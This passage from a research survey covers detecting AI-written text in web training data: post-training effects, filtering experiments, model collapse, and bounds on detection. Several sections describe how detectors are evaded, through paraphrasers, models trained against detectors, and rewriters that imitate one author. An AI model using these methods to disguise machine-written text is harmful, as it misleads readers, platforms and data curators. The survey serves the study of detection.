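Post-training lowered the model's Pangram score by more than 80 points, while filtering the pretraining data could have raised the base model's score by at most 1.2 points. For a model like this one, any effect of filtering on the base model is too small for these detectors to measure, and post-training then makes the text recognisable as AI-written again.

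Other studies agree that post-training makes a model's text easier to detect. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also had a model continue human-written openings before and after post-training. Detectors flagged the post-trained version more often, and its word sequences were less typical of a large reference corpus. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training in which a model learns to produce answers that score well on a measure of human preference. This training made answers longer, more repetitive, and easier for both a trained detector and a zero-shot detector to identify.

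Base-model text still seems to differ from human writing. Detectors are trained mainly on the output of finished chatbots, and a base model may lack the habits they detect, much as GPT-5 lacked the habits of GPT-4. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) supports this explanation. Its detector, DivEye, measures how the predictability of the words varies through a text. After training on output from eight versions of a model, including the base version, it classified base-model text with 97.33% accuracy. It made no errors on text from versions tuned on pairs of better and worse answers or trained to reason before answering. The dataset had only 600 texts, but the results suggest that base-model text is already detectable and that post-training makes it easier to detect.

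A model that imitates people closely enough can be hard to catch, even for a detector trained on its output. *When Detection Fails* (2025) compared tweets by an ordinary version of GPT-4o with tweets by fine-tuned versions, which had been trained further on a smaller, specialised dataset. A detector trained for the task recognised the ordinary version's tweets perfectly, but its accuracy fell by nearly 30 percentage points on the version fine-tuned with the most data. Tweets are short, and fine-tuning on one kind of text trains a model to imitate it much more intensively than pretraining on a slightly cleaner web does. Still, the result shows that fine-tuning on more human text can make a model harder to detect, which filtering its pretraining data probably cannot do.

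Synthetic text in the pretraining data, however, seems to make a model easier to detect. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) finds that detectors flag Qwen3-8B more than the other base models it tests, and suggests that the large amount of synthetic data in that model's pretraining mixture may be the reason. That data was included deliberately, so a web filter would not remove it. But if synthetic text that gets in incidentally from the web has a similar effect, filtering it out would make a base model somewhat harder to detect.

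This is hard to check on current models because there are no versions of them trained without AI-written text to compare them with. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that recent base models such as Llama may already have trained on other models' output. It treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean example and compares it to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which scientists value for being free of fallout.

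### What survives post-training

Nearly all the synthetic text on the web comes from chatbots and other finished products, which have been post-trained. Filtering the pretraining corpus therefore affects how well the next filter works only if that corpus still has a recognisable effect on a model's writing after post-training. Post-training uses different data, often including answers written by other models, which a filter on web pages doesn't screen.

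Mansour and Heckel provide the best evidence that small filtering decisions leave traces in a model. They studied open datasets built from Common Crawl with similar cleaning and deduplication steps. They trained a small language model to tell two of these datasets, C4 and FineWeb, apart, and it was right about 88% of the time. Two machine learning researchers who studied examples and then spent an hour and a half on 100 texts averaged 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

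These traces carried over almost fully into text that models generated. For three datasets with more distinct filtering (DCLM-Baseline, RefinedWeb and FineWeb-Edu), a classifier assigned original documents to the right dataset with 89.8% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. A classifier trained only on the original documents reached 89.2% on text generated by models pretrained on the three datasets.

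So a model's output can reveal how its training data was filtered, even when people can barely see the difference. This is weaker evidence for selection than it first appears, for two reasons. First, the differences between these datasets affect nearly every document. DCLM-Baseline's text extraction often puts a blank line between sentences, and FineWeb-Edu keeps mostly educational pages. An AI-text filter changes the corpus much less, since in the example above it mainly swaps 12% of style A for more human text. Second, the models in this test had only been pretrained.

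To get a rough idea of what happens when a finished chatbot handles the text, consider another of their experiments, in which they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite documents from C4 and FineWeb and trained new classifiers on the results. Accuracy fell from 87% on the originals to 83% when the prompt asked for a sentence-by-sentence rewrite, 80% for a freer rewrite, and 66% when the prompt also discouraged lists, paragraph breaks and other formatting. The chatbot's own style weakened the traces but didn't remove them. However, some of what remained was the documents' subject matter, which would not help anyone evade a detector.

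### Ten generations with a detector in the loop

*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, by George Drayson, Emine Yilmaz and Vasileios Lampos, is the fullest test of a detector inside a training loop. It examines whether a detector can stop models from degrading over repeated rounds of training, but its results are also relevant to whether later models become harder to detect. The details here come from a May 2025 preprint. The published version, from November 2025, covers four models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters and reaches the same overall conclusion.

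The experiment started with high-quality Wikipedia articles, cut into pieces of 512 tokens. A first model, fine-tuned on the human text, received the first half of each piece and wrote a new second half. These continuations became synthetic training data for the next model, and so on for ten generations, numbered 0 to 9. Each generation started from the same pretrained model, either GPT-2 or SmolLM2, a family of small open models from Hugging Face. In the main test, every training pool after the first held equal amounts of human and synthetic text, with no labels to distinguish them.

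The detector was ModernBERT, a language model with 150 million parameters, fine-tuned on MAGE, a benchmark of text from 27 models. It had an AUROC of 0.986 on text like its training data and 0.943 on unfamiliar kinds of text by GPT-4, whose writing was not in its training data.

Instead of deleting flagged documents, they resampled the pool. Each document's chance of selection was proportional to a weight:

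wᵢ = (1 − q(xᵢ))ᵇ / Σⱼ (1 − q(xⱼ))ᵇ

Here q(xᵢ) is the detector's estimate of the probability that a machine wrote document i, and b controls how strongly that estimate affects the document's chance of being drawn. With b = 1, a document with q = 0.1 is 1.8 times as likely to be drawn as one with q = 0.5. With b = 10, the setting for GPT-2 and the smaller SmolLM2 models, it is about 360 times as likely. The sample contained one and a half times as many documents as the pool, counting repeats, with a cap on how often any one document could appear (ten times for GPT-2).

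They compared this method with training on the whole pool and with a perfect filter that removed every synthetic document. They mainly measured perplexity on human-written test articles (lower is better). In one setting, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29.2 to 31.3 over the ten generations without the detector, but only from 29.3 to 29.5 with it. The final model's perplexity was lower with the detector in all 12 combinations of model, sampling method and data mixture, by 1.5–7.4% in 11 of them and by 26% in the other.

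When half the pool was human-written, the detector even outperformed the perfect filter. Drayson and colleagues take this as a sign that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. But some of the advantage could come from longer training, because the resampled training set was three times the size of the human half of the pool, which is all that a perfect filter would leave.

The benefit was smaller for the largest model, which had 1.7 billion parameters. Its best settings were also much milder, with b = 1 and no document used more than three times. Either synthetic text harmed the larger model less, or the detector was less reliable on that model's writing.

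In the unfiltered loop, where models trained on the whole pool, later generations' text became easier to detect because it grew less like human writing. This is the opposite of what the selection argument might suggest. How the text changed depended on how the models chose their words. It became more predictable when GPT-2 picked each word from its 50 most likely candidates, and less predictable and increasingly incoherent when it sampled from all possible words. Both kinds of text were easier for the detector to recognise. With resampling, the predictability of the text barely changed from one generation to the next.

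A filter can therefore make later models harder to detect just by preventing them from getting worse. Drayson and colleagues did not compare the detector with random deletion that left the same amount of synthetic text, so we can't tell whether selecting for text that fools the detector added to this effect. Selection should have been more likely to have an effect with their method than with an ordinary filter, because a synthetic document that completely fooled the detector could appear in the training set up to ten times, while a filter that only deletes would have kept one copy. Curators who worry about selection therefore have a reason to avoid such steep upweighting.

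The researchers also had to update the detector for newer models. The version trained on MAGE was only 60% accurate on text from the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 with one sampling method, and 40% with another. They trained a new detector on a larger collection, which included part of the RAID benchmark, and used it for all SmolLM2 models. The detector stayed the same within each run.

The experiment differs from a web-scale training loop in several ways. The models were small, and the researchers fine-tuned them rather than pretraining each generation from scratch, which would have cost too much. Every synthetic document began with 256 tokens of human writing. The synthetic text in each run came from one family of models, whereas a web crawl contains text from many. The researchers also did no post-training between generations, which is the step that does most to make a chatbot's text recognisable.

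### The experiment that is still missing

*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of choosing text by a detector's score. It ran three rounds of generation, selection and fine-tuning, starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In each round, the current model wrote 160 short texts about financial risk, and a selection rule kept 80 of them for training. One rule used a detector trained to tell seven language models and human writers apart. It kept the texts that were hardest to attribute, meaning those with the smallest gap between the detector's scores for the two most likely sources. A second rule kept the texts that were most predictable to another language model, and a third chose at random.

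All three rules led to nearly the same decline. Perplexity on human-written financial text rose by an average of 7.4 points per generation with the detector, 7.5 with the predictability rule and 7.4 with random choice, even though fewer than half of the texts chosen by the detector and the predictability rule were the same. With five runs for each of those two rules, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 points per generation, so smaller effects remain possible.

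Training on the texts that a detector scored as most ambiguous was about as harmful as training on random ones. This is useful evidence about quality, but it doesn't settle the question of detectability, because Armstrong measured how well the final models predicted human text and did not test whether the detector's accuracy changed on their output. The training data also contained no human text, and the detector was used to choose among machine-written texts instead of separating them from human ones.

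No published experiment appears to have filtered a corpus with a detector, pretrained a model on what was left, and tested the same detector on that model's output over several rounds. Such an experiment would take a moderate amount of compute. Hugging Face's comparison of web snapshots used a little over 300 GPU-hours for each 1.8-billion-parameter model. Comparing an unfiltered corpus, a filtered one and one with random deletion over three rounds, with two models per condition in each round, would require 18 such models, or roughly 5,600 GPU-hours before post-training and detection. If the detector flagged 7.7% of one model's output and 3.8% of the other's, as in the first column of the table above, about 540 texts from each would usually be enough to show the difference. Chance variation between training runs could hide a smaller difference, so the number of models would matter more than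 the number of texts. Testing each model before and after post-training would also show directly how much of the inherited style remains when its writing is published.

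## Deliberate evasion and the limits of detection

Unlike selection, deliberate evasion is intentional, but pretraining filters are rarely its target. Disguised pages mostly reach training data as a by-product.

### Who disguises machine-written text

In *AuthorMist*, David and Gervais (2025) present a tool that rewrites text to get past AI detectors, which they see as a threat to authors' privacy and freedom. They say that students, content creators and professionals who draft with AI risk having their work flagged. Student essays rarely reach the open web, but blog posts, product reviews and articles written for search traffic do.

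Many owners of machine-written websites want that traffic because it earns them money. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found that 79.6% of the sites with mostly machine-written prose in its Common Crawl sample had a clear financial reason to attract visitors, such as advertisements, affiliate links or a service to sell, compared with 59.9% of other sites.

These owners may still have little reason to hide how they write, because search engines may barely penalise machine-written text. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, and the machine-written sites had a median rank of 12, against 11 for the others. Some owners don't even remove stray chatbot formatting. On one site, every car-maintenance guide from after ChatGPT's release began with a scrap of code formatting left by a chatbot.

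Most machine-written pages are probably not disguised to evade detection, though there seems to be no measurement of the share that are. That share would be hard to measure because a good disguise also hides a page from anyone trying to count it.

### Paraphrasing

The first results came in 2023, when *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, by Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues, introduced DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model that rewrites whole paragraphs. David and Gervais cite its effect on DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector of the time. When set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts, DetectGPT caught 70.3% of the machine-written texts before rewriting and 4.6% after.

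In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues used a much smaller paraphraser to rewrite 1,000 news passages generated by GPT-2. Paraphrasing lowered DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.598. A trained detector from OpenAI held up better. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of passages it caught fell from 100% to about 92%, and to 80% when the evader could score ten paraphrases of each passage and keep the best one. Sadasivan and colleagues suspect that the trained detectors had an advantage because their training data may have included the same human texts.

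Human raters also assessed passages that DIPPER had rewritten up to five times in a row. They judged that 70% preserved the content well and 89% were well written.

Plain paraphrasing works unevenly against later detectors. In David and Gervais's tests, DIPPER's rewrites passed the commercial detector Winston AI 99% of the time and GPTZero 64% of the time, but Originality.ai only 3% of the time. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) even found that DIPPER made machine-written Reddit comments slightly easier for Binoculars to recognise. A paraphraser is itself a language model, so it can replace one set of machine-writing patterns with another.

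### Models trained against detectors

An evader can instead train a model to get past a detector. The model writes several versions of a text, the detector scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind rated as human-written.

*Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) showed that this takes little data. In the workshop version (Nicks et al., 2023), less than a day of training a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters cut the AUROC of an OpenAI detector from 0.84 to 0.62, while the model's perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 8.7 to 9.0. At a perplexity of 9.9, the AUROC fell to 0.30, so the detector usually rated the model's text as more human than the human text. The training also helped the model evade detectors it had not been trained against.

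This last result matters most for a training corpus, because a writer who wants to get past a school or a platform tests against the detectors those institutions use. The text may also pass a curator's filter, depending on how well the same changes work against a different detector.

David and Gervais trained six copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, each against one detector, and tested every copy on all six detectors. The texts were 300 news summaries that recent chatbots had paraphrased. The table gives the share of texts that each of four commercial detectors classified as human:

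| Detector tested | No disguise | Disguise trained against OpenAI's detector | Disguise trained against GPTZero | Disguise trained against Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 4% | 2% | 92% | 84% |
| Originality.ai | 0% | 0% | 44% | 94% |
| Sapling | 2% | 2% | 99% | 100% |
| Winston AI | 33% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Training a language model to evade OpenAI's old open detector did not help it evade GPTZero or Originality.ai. Training against Originality.ai helped it evade almost all of the six detectors, with an average success rate of 95%. Evasion seems to transfer well when the model is trained against a good detector.

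These success rates apply at the detectors' usual thresholds. On the most successful disguise, GPTZero's AUROC was still 0.84 and Originality.ai's was 0.80. Both detectors tended to score the disguised texts as more likely to be AI-written than the human ones, so a curator who lowered the threshold would catch more of them but also wrongly flag more human text.

*StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) trained one model against two detectors at once and tested it on 14,656 machine-written texts. At a 1% false-flag rate, the average catch rate of four detectors, two of which were not used in training, fell from 45% to 2.4%. The catch rate fell from 36.7% to 0.2% for Binoculars, run on small GPT-2 models, and from 84.3% to 8.9% for a detector trained on the MAGE benchmark. With a looser threshold that allowed a 5% false-flag rate, the MAGE detector caught 27.2%.

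The disguise badly damaged the text. An automatic judge rated the quality of the rewrites 2.5 out of 5, against 3.8 for ordinary paraphrases. On a test of whether the original and the rewrite imply each other, the rewrites scored 0.32, against 0.97 for ordinary paraphrases, so many of them probably changed the meaning. Someone who only wants search traffic might accept that, but a student or a journalist probably would not.

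*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) describes two entries in a competition to write text that unseen detectors would classify as human. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a copy of a strong detector from the previous year. That detector classified 39 of 66 texts as human when the model had one attempt at each, and 65 when it had up to ten. Against the competition's own detectors, the two entries placed only sixth and seventh.

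Their model had learned to produce a kind of text that one detector misclassified, not to write like a person. Its texts were about a third shorter than before training, with a narrower vocabulary and more repeated phrases.

A disguise that transfers well can matter even if few people use it. In the earlier example, a filter with a catch rate of 95% cut the synthetic share from 24% to 1.6%. If a tenth of the synthetic pages have a disguise that always gets past the filter, that share rises to about 4.4%, and roughly 70% of the remaining synthetic pages are disguised.

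### Retrained detectors and stylistic fingerprints

Ranganath and Ramesh doubt that adding disguised text to a detector's training data can protect it against evasion in general, because there are so many ways to rewrite a text that a detector hardened against one may still miss another. They cite RAID, the benchmark behind the catch rates for Open Pangram and Binoculars, where no detector withstood every attack. A hardened detector can also perform poorly at ordinary detection. RADAR's developers trained it in competition with a paraphraser, but in He and Govindan's tests on web pages its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.98 for Binoculars.

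Rescoring a stored crawl helps catch disguised AI text as well as text from new models. Before rescoring, a curator can buy samples from rewriting services and retrain the detector on them. An evader would then have had to fool a detector built after the text was crawled.

Detectors can also look at features that evasion leaves unchanged. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested StyleDetect, a detector based on a model that recognises authors. That model turns each text into a list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to texts by the same person, whatever their subject. StyleDetect compares a new text with 100 known examples of machine writing.

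The researchers trained three small language models to prefer whatever a chosen detector rated as more human. In a separate test, they had other programs rewrite machine-written comments. The figures are AUROCs:

| Disguise | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained models* | | | |
| None | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Trained against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
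| Trained against StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| *Rewritten comments* | | | |
| None | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Paraphrase by DIPPER | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Style transfer by TinyStyler | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The training barely weakened StyleDetect, even when the researchers targeted that detector. TinyStyler, a program that imitates a given author, weakened StyleDetect the most but made the comments much easier for the other two detectors to recognise.

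Part of StyleDetect's advantage came from its examples. In the test of trained models, the same model had written the 100 examples before it learned to evade, but a curator usually doesn't know which model wrote a page. To check how much the examples helped, the researchers gave them to a detector that compares meaning instead of style. It scored only 0.67, and evasion training hardly changed that. They also report that StyleDetect still worked with examples from other models.

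However, the same researchers built an attack that defeats style-based detection. They argue that earlier attacks failed because they were designed to avoid sounding like a machine, but not to sound like any particular person. Their rewriter imitates one person from 16 samples of that person's writing, and they trained it against a detector that had learned to recognise its output. On single texts, it evaded all nine detectors they tried, including three based on style.

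The attack is slow, taking 5.6 seconds for a short text on one A100 graphics processor. But 10,000 short texts would take only about 16 hours, which would not stop a determined website owner.

### A limit on every detector

Each of these contests pits one disguise against particular detectors. Sadasivan and colleagues also asked how well the best possible detector could do. The answer depends on the total variation distance between machine and human writing, which *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines as:

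TV(M, H) = max over E of |P_M(E) − P_H(E)|

M and H are the probability distributions of machine and human texts. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between M(E) and H(E) for any set of texts E. For example, if 60% of machine texts and 40% of human texts contain an em dash, the set of texts with em dashes gives a difference of 0.2. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

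A detector at a fixed threshold also picks out a set, namely the texts it flags. Its catch rate is the probability of that set under M, and its false-flag rate is the probability under H. The catch rate therefore cannot exceed the false-flag rate by more than TV. Since it cannot exceed 1 either, a detector with a false-flag rate of x has a catch rate of at most x + TV or 1, whichever is smaller. The AUROC is the average catch rate over all false-flag rates from 0 to 1, and averaging this limit gives Sadasivan and colleagues' bound:

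AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false-flag rate of 1%, the catch rate can be at most 21%, so even the best possible filter would reduce a synthetic share of 24% only to about 20%. Schnell expresses the same limit as an error rate. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), which is 40% here, compared with 50% for random guessing. No classifier can do better, because where the two kinds of writing overlap, the text does not contain the information needed to tell them apart.

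The bound is a theorem, but how much it matters depends on the actual distance between human and AI-written text. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better language models imitate people more closely, which would shrink that distance over time. Their evidence comes from small networks that learned artificial three-word sequences and from GPT-2 models of increasing size. In both cases, larger models came closer to the text they had trained on.

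Post-training, however, moves a finished chatbot's writing away from ordinary human text. The bound can also be used in reverse to estimate that distance from a detector's results. Pangram 4.1's catch rate of 96.7%, with almost no false flags, implies a distance of about 0.97 or more. At that distance, the theorem hardly limits the detection of undisguised chatbot prose.

Text that defeats a detector can still be far from human writing. On *StealthRL*'s rewrites, Binoculars had an AUROC of only 0.055 because it rated nearly all of them as more human than typical human writing. Reversing its ranking would give an AUROC of 0.945 on the same texts, which by the bound requires a distance of at least 0.67 between the rewrites and human writing. A curator could therefore look for scores that are unusually human as well as scores that suggest machine writing. This would also remove some unusual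 human prose, and an evader who knew about the rule could aim for scores in the middle.

### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but object to applying it to one text at a time. Someone checking whether a bot runs a social media account can read all its posts. If one source wrote them all, small differences between AI and human writing become easier to detect as the number of posts grows.

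Suppose em dashes are the only difference between human and machine writing, and 60% of machine texts and 40% of human ones contain one, so that TV = 0.2. A rule that calls a text machine-written if it contains an em dash is right 60% of the time. If we have 15 texts from the same source and call the source a machine when most of them contain an em dash, we are right 79% of the time. With 101 texts, we are right 98% of the time. If the shares were 55% and 45%, we would need about 400 texts to reach 98%.

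Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general version. If TV = δ for single texts, the number of texts needed for an AUROC of ε grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

However small δ is, enough texts will reveal the source, as long as δ is not exactly zero.

The theorem requires that all the texts come from the same source and that each be an independent sample of its writing. It also requires the best possible detector, which compares the exact probability of the texts under the human and AI distributions. Nobody knows those probabilities for real writing. A second version of the theorem allows related texts, such as several passages on one topic, but requires more of them because each adds less new evidence. This version better fits a website, where pages often share a subject and a template.

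Their experiments are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two texts from the same source instead of one. If scores are roughly normally distributed, averaging two independent ones would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else about the paired data may have helped.

Rivera Soto and colleagues set a harder test by averaging detector scores over several disguised texts. Five Reddit comments were enough to recognise text from a model trained to evade Fast-DetectGPT. Their own style-imitating rewriter evaded detection for up to 50 comments, but five samples were enough to detect it on blogs, which differ from the Reddit comments it had trained on. They conclude that detection should focus on sources, such as an author, an account or a publication, rather than single documents.

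A web curator is unusually well placed to do this because a crawl often contains hundreds of pages from the same site, whereas a teacher may have only one essay by a new student.

### Judging whole websites

He and Govindan's *DeGenTWeb* classifies a site from 15 of its pages. The program extracts the main text and drops pages that are short, not in English, or mostly copied from elsewhere on the site. A quality filter built for pretraining data also removes lists and menus. Binoculars scores the remaining pages, and a simple classifier labels the site based on the spread of the 15 scores.

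The researchers needed sites of known origin to train and test the program. For human writing, they took 10,000 sites from a 2014 crawl. For machine writing, they used eight language models to replace the main text of every sampled page on 1,172 such sites, and they built 84 more sites with two commercial AI website builders. In 90% of their 30 trials, the program wrongly flagged at most 0.12% of the human sites and missed at most 1.5% of the sites with replaced text. With only one page per site, those limits rose to 0.70% and 15.2%.

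It also wrongly flagged at most 3 of the 328 sites that a model had only polished. One of the human-written sites it wrongly flagged hosts the Bible, which language models can predict as easily as the other famous texts that cause errors in Binoculars.

The researchers then applied the program to 117,069 sites from Common Crawl and classified 7.3% of them as mostly machine-written. Among sites whose earliest sampled page dates from the second half of 2022, the share was 2.0%. It reached 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and was 20.9% for early 2026, though the recent figures are probably too low.

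In September 2026, the website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool. He and Govindan generated 67 new sites with it, and *DeGenTWeb* recognised none of them as AI-generated. The median page had a Binoculars score of 0.97, close to the human average of 1, compared with 0.86 for Wix sites from 2025. *DeGenTWeb* also missed every site written with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. Nobody had disguised these pages, but the detector was out of date, and combining pages helps only if each one carries some signal.

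Binoculars scores still carried a little signal. On an equal mix of new Wix posts and old human pages, the best single threshold classified at most 62.5% of the pages correctly. That is about as weak a signal as the em dash in the example above, so 15 pages per site would probably be too few even for a classifier retrained on such sites. Pangram's commercial detector, however, classified all 1,320 of these pages correctly, and with its scores *DeGenTWeb* recognised every new Wix site.

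Classifying 100,000 sites cost about $300 with Binoculars and would cost more than $100,000 with Pangram, the better detector. Judging each site from a sample makes a commercial detector more affordable than scoring every page would, because a site with 10,000 posts needs the same 15 checks as a small one.

A curator could use the method on only 9% of the 1.3 million sites in the Common Crawl sample, because the rest had fewer than 15 suitable pages. Those 9% are larger than average and so hold more than 9% of the text, but a curator would have to judge pages from the other sites individually. A wrong decision about a site also does more harm than one about a page, since it removes or keeps the whole site.

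On many sites, the text does not all come from one source. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with pages dated both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14% of them, the later pages scored as clearly more machine-like than the earlier ones. When they shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed such a change. A curator could judge the old and new pages of these sites separately. An owner who mixes human and machine pages from the start is harder to handle, because *DeGenTWeb* flags a site only when nearly all its prose looks machine-written.

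A curator could pool pages from sites that share an owner, which would help with sites too small to judge alone. The researchers found 18 machine-written sites whose advertising income goes into one account. Each has between 8,358 and 26,316 posts on a narrow subject, all credited to an invented author. But shared ownership alone does not show that a site is machine-written. Of the 85 groups that the researchers linked through advertising accounts or affiliate tags, 24 also included sites that were not mostly machine-written.

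### Scoring whole corpora

*SynthSentry* scores a whole corpus or a shard, which is a batch of documents that a developer stores and processes together. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly frequency drops from common word sequences to rare ones, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. Researchers expect synthetic text to have a narrower vocabulary, fewer rare sequences and less disagreement between the models.

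It then combines the three measurements into one distance from clean text:

s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f holds the corpus's three measurements, μ holds their averages in human text from before language models were common, and Σ describes how the measurements vary and move together in that text. A corpus with unusual measurements gets a high score, and Σ prevents two related measurements from counting twice.

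So far, its developers have tested the method only at toy scale, and they assume that nobody is trying to evade it. In the main test, they built 36 corpora of 20 documents each from eight human-style sentences and six repetitive templates. The combined score ranked the corpora by their synthetic share with a correlation of 0.930, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Vocabulary variety alone did better, at 0.969. Repetitive templates are easy to spot by their vocabulary, so the test gives little evidence of how well either measure would work on fluent chatbot prose. The developers also haven't yet compared the method with the simplest alternative, averaging an ordinary detector's scores over each shard.

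On one processor core, the scoring took 3,674 to 7,047 hours per billion tokens. At that rate, scoring 4.5 trillion tokens, roughly the web portion of Olmo 3's mixture, would take 17 to 32 million hours. The three language models account for nearly all of this time. Running them only on the shards that the two faster measurements leave uncertain would cut the time by about 62%. Graphics processors should reduce it much further, because the three models together have less than a tenth of Open Pangram's parameters, but the developers had none to test on.

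They also tested what happens when a curator deletes the highest-scoring shards. They mixed eight invented facts into a small collection that was 70% synthetic, removed different fractions of its 37 shards, and trained a small model on what was left. When they removed 60% of the shards, the model recalled as many facts as before, either all eight or seven, depending on the kind of synthetic text. When they removed 75%, it recalled only six or five, because the deletion had begun to remove the documents that contained the facts. The deletion had no offsetting benefit, because the synthetic text had not stopped the model from learning the facts.

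A shard is also a less natural unit than a website. Its documents usually come from many sources, so evidence about one document is little help in judging the next, and a high score shows only that the shard as a whole looks unusual. Deleting the shard removes its human-written documents too. To decide how many of the ranked shards to delete, a curator also needs a separate estimate of how much of the corpus is synthetic.

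## What the missed text does to the next model

Every filter lets some synthetic text through, so how good a filter has to be depends on how much harm that text does. Some papers conclude that training on it eventually makes models collapse, and others that it helps them learn faster. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about how much human text stays in the training data and what is wrong with the synthetic text.

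### How rare cases disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and a late stage of model collapse. Early on, a model loses information about rare cases. Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

The main cause is chance. Suppose a collection of 1,000 human documents includes one about a rare disease. A model learns the frequency of every topic exactly and writes 1,000 new documents, and the next model trains only on those. On average, one new document will be about the disease, but the chance that none is equals 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case the next model never encounters the disease, and neither does any model after it. If the topic survives the first round, a later round can still lose it. These are the approximate chances that a topic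 has vanished:

| Documents on the topic at the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 of 1,000 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 of 1,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Real language models differ from this example in two ways. They give some probability to things they have never seen, which slows the loss. But they usually favour likely words when they write, which speeds it up.

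Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia articles. Each model was given passages of 64 tokens and generated the next 64, and the next model trained on these continuations. The first model, trained on the real articles, had a perplexity of 34 on human test text. When later models trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When every round also included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

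By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition made the models choose worse continuations, and perplexity doubled.

The way the models chose words probably sped up the loss. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to drop unusual ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that models deteriorated faster when they sampled at a low temperature, which also favours likely words.

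### Keeping the human text

Gerstgrasser and colleagues questioned the assumption that new data replaces old data. They pretrained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The "real" data was therefore synthetic too, but it served as the fixed standard for measuring later models. In each round, the current model wrote a new collection of the same size.

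When the researchers replaced the old stories with the new ones, the models' test loss rose, meaning the models got worse at predicting the original kind of story. When the researchers kept all the earlier stories and added the new ones, the loss stayed level or fell. The larger training set does not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

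The researchers also worked out the error exactly for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model that predicts an answer as a weighted sum of its inputs. With d inputs, T examples per round and random noise of variance σ² in the answers, the error after n rounds is:

- if new data replaces old: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n
- if data accumulates: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the first model's if each round's data replaces the previous round's, but only 1.55 times if the data accumulates. With accumulation, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's, no matter how many rounds follow. This is because the data from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set at that point, so its noise has 1/i of the effect on the model and 1/i² of the effect on the squared error.

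A model can lose some of the variety in its training data even when its error stays bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same comparison on models that generate pictures of faces. With accumulated data, the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories.

Accumulation also needs an ever-larger training set. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore added a third arrangement, in which all the data stays available but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. The paper compared this with replacement and accumulation in five settings, including pretraining on TinyStories. Training on the fixed-size sample worked worse than full accumulation but better than replacement, and the loss usually levelled off.

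They also fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Google model on different mixtures of human and synthetic examples. With 1,024 human examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,000 synthetic ones improved the model. With more human examples, adding synthetic ones almost always made it worse, and removing all the synthetic examples sometimes helped more than doubling the number of human ones did. This favours strict filtering when human text is plentiful. But the test used at most 12,000 human examples and one model's output, which is far from a web-scale pretraining corpus.

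### Harm from a small share

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, also starting from linear regression. They keep the synthetic share p fixed while the total number of examples n grows. When n is much larger than d, the error is approximately:

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

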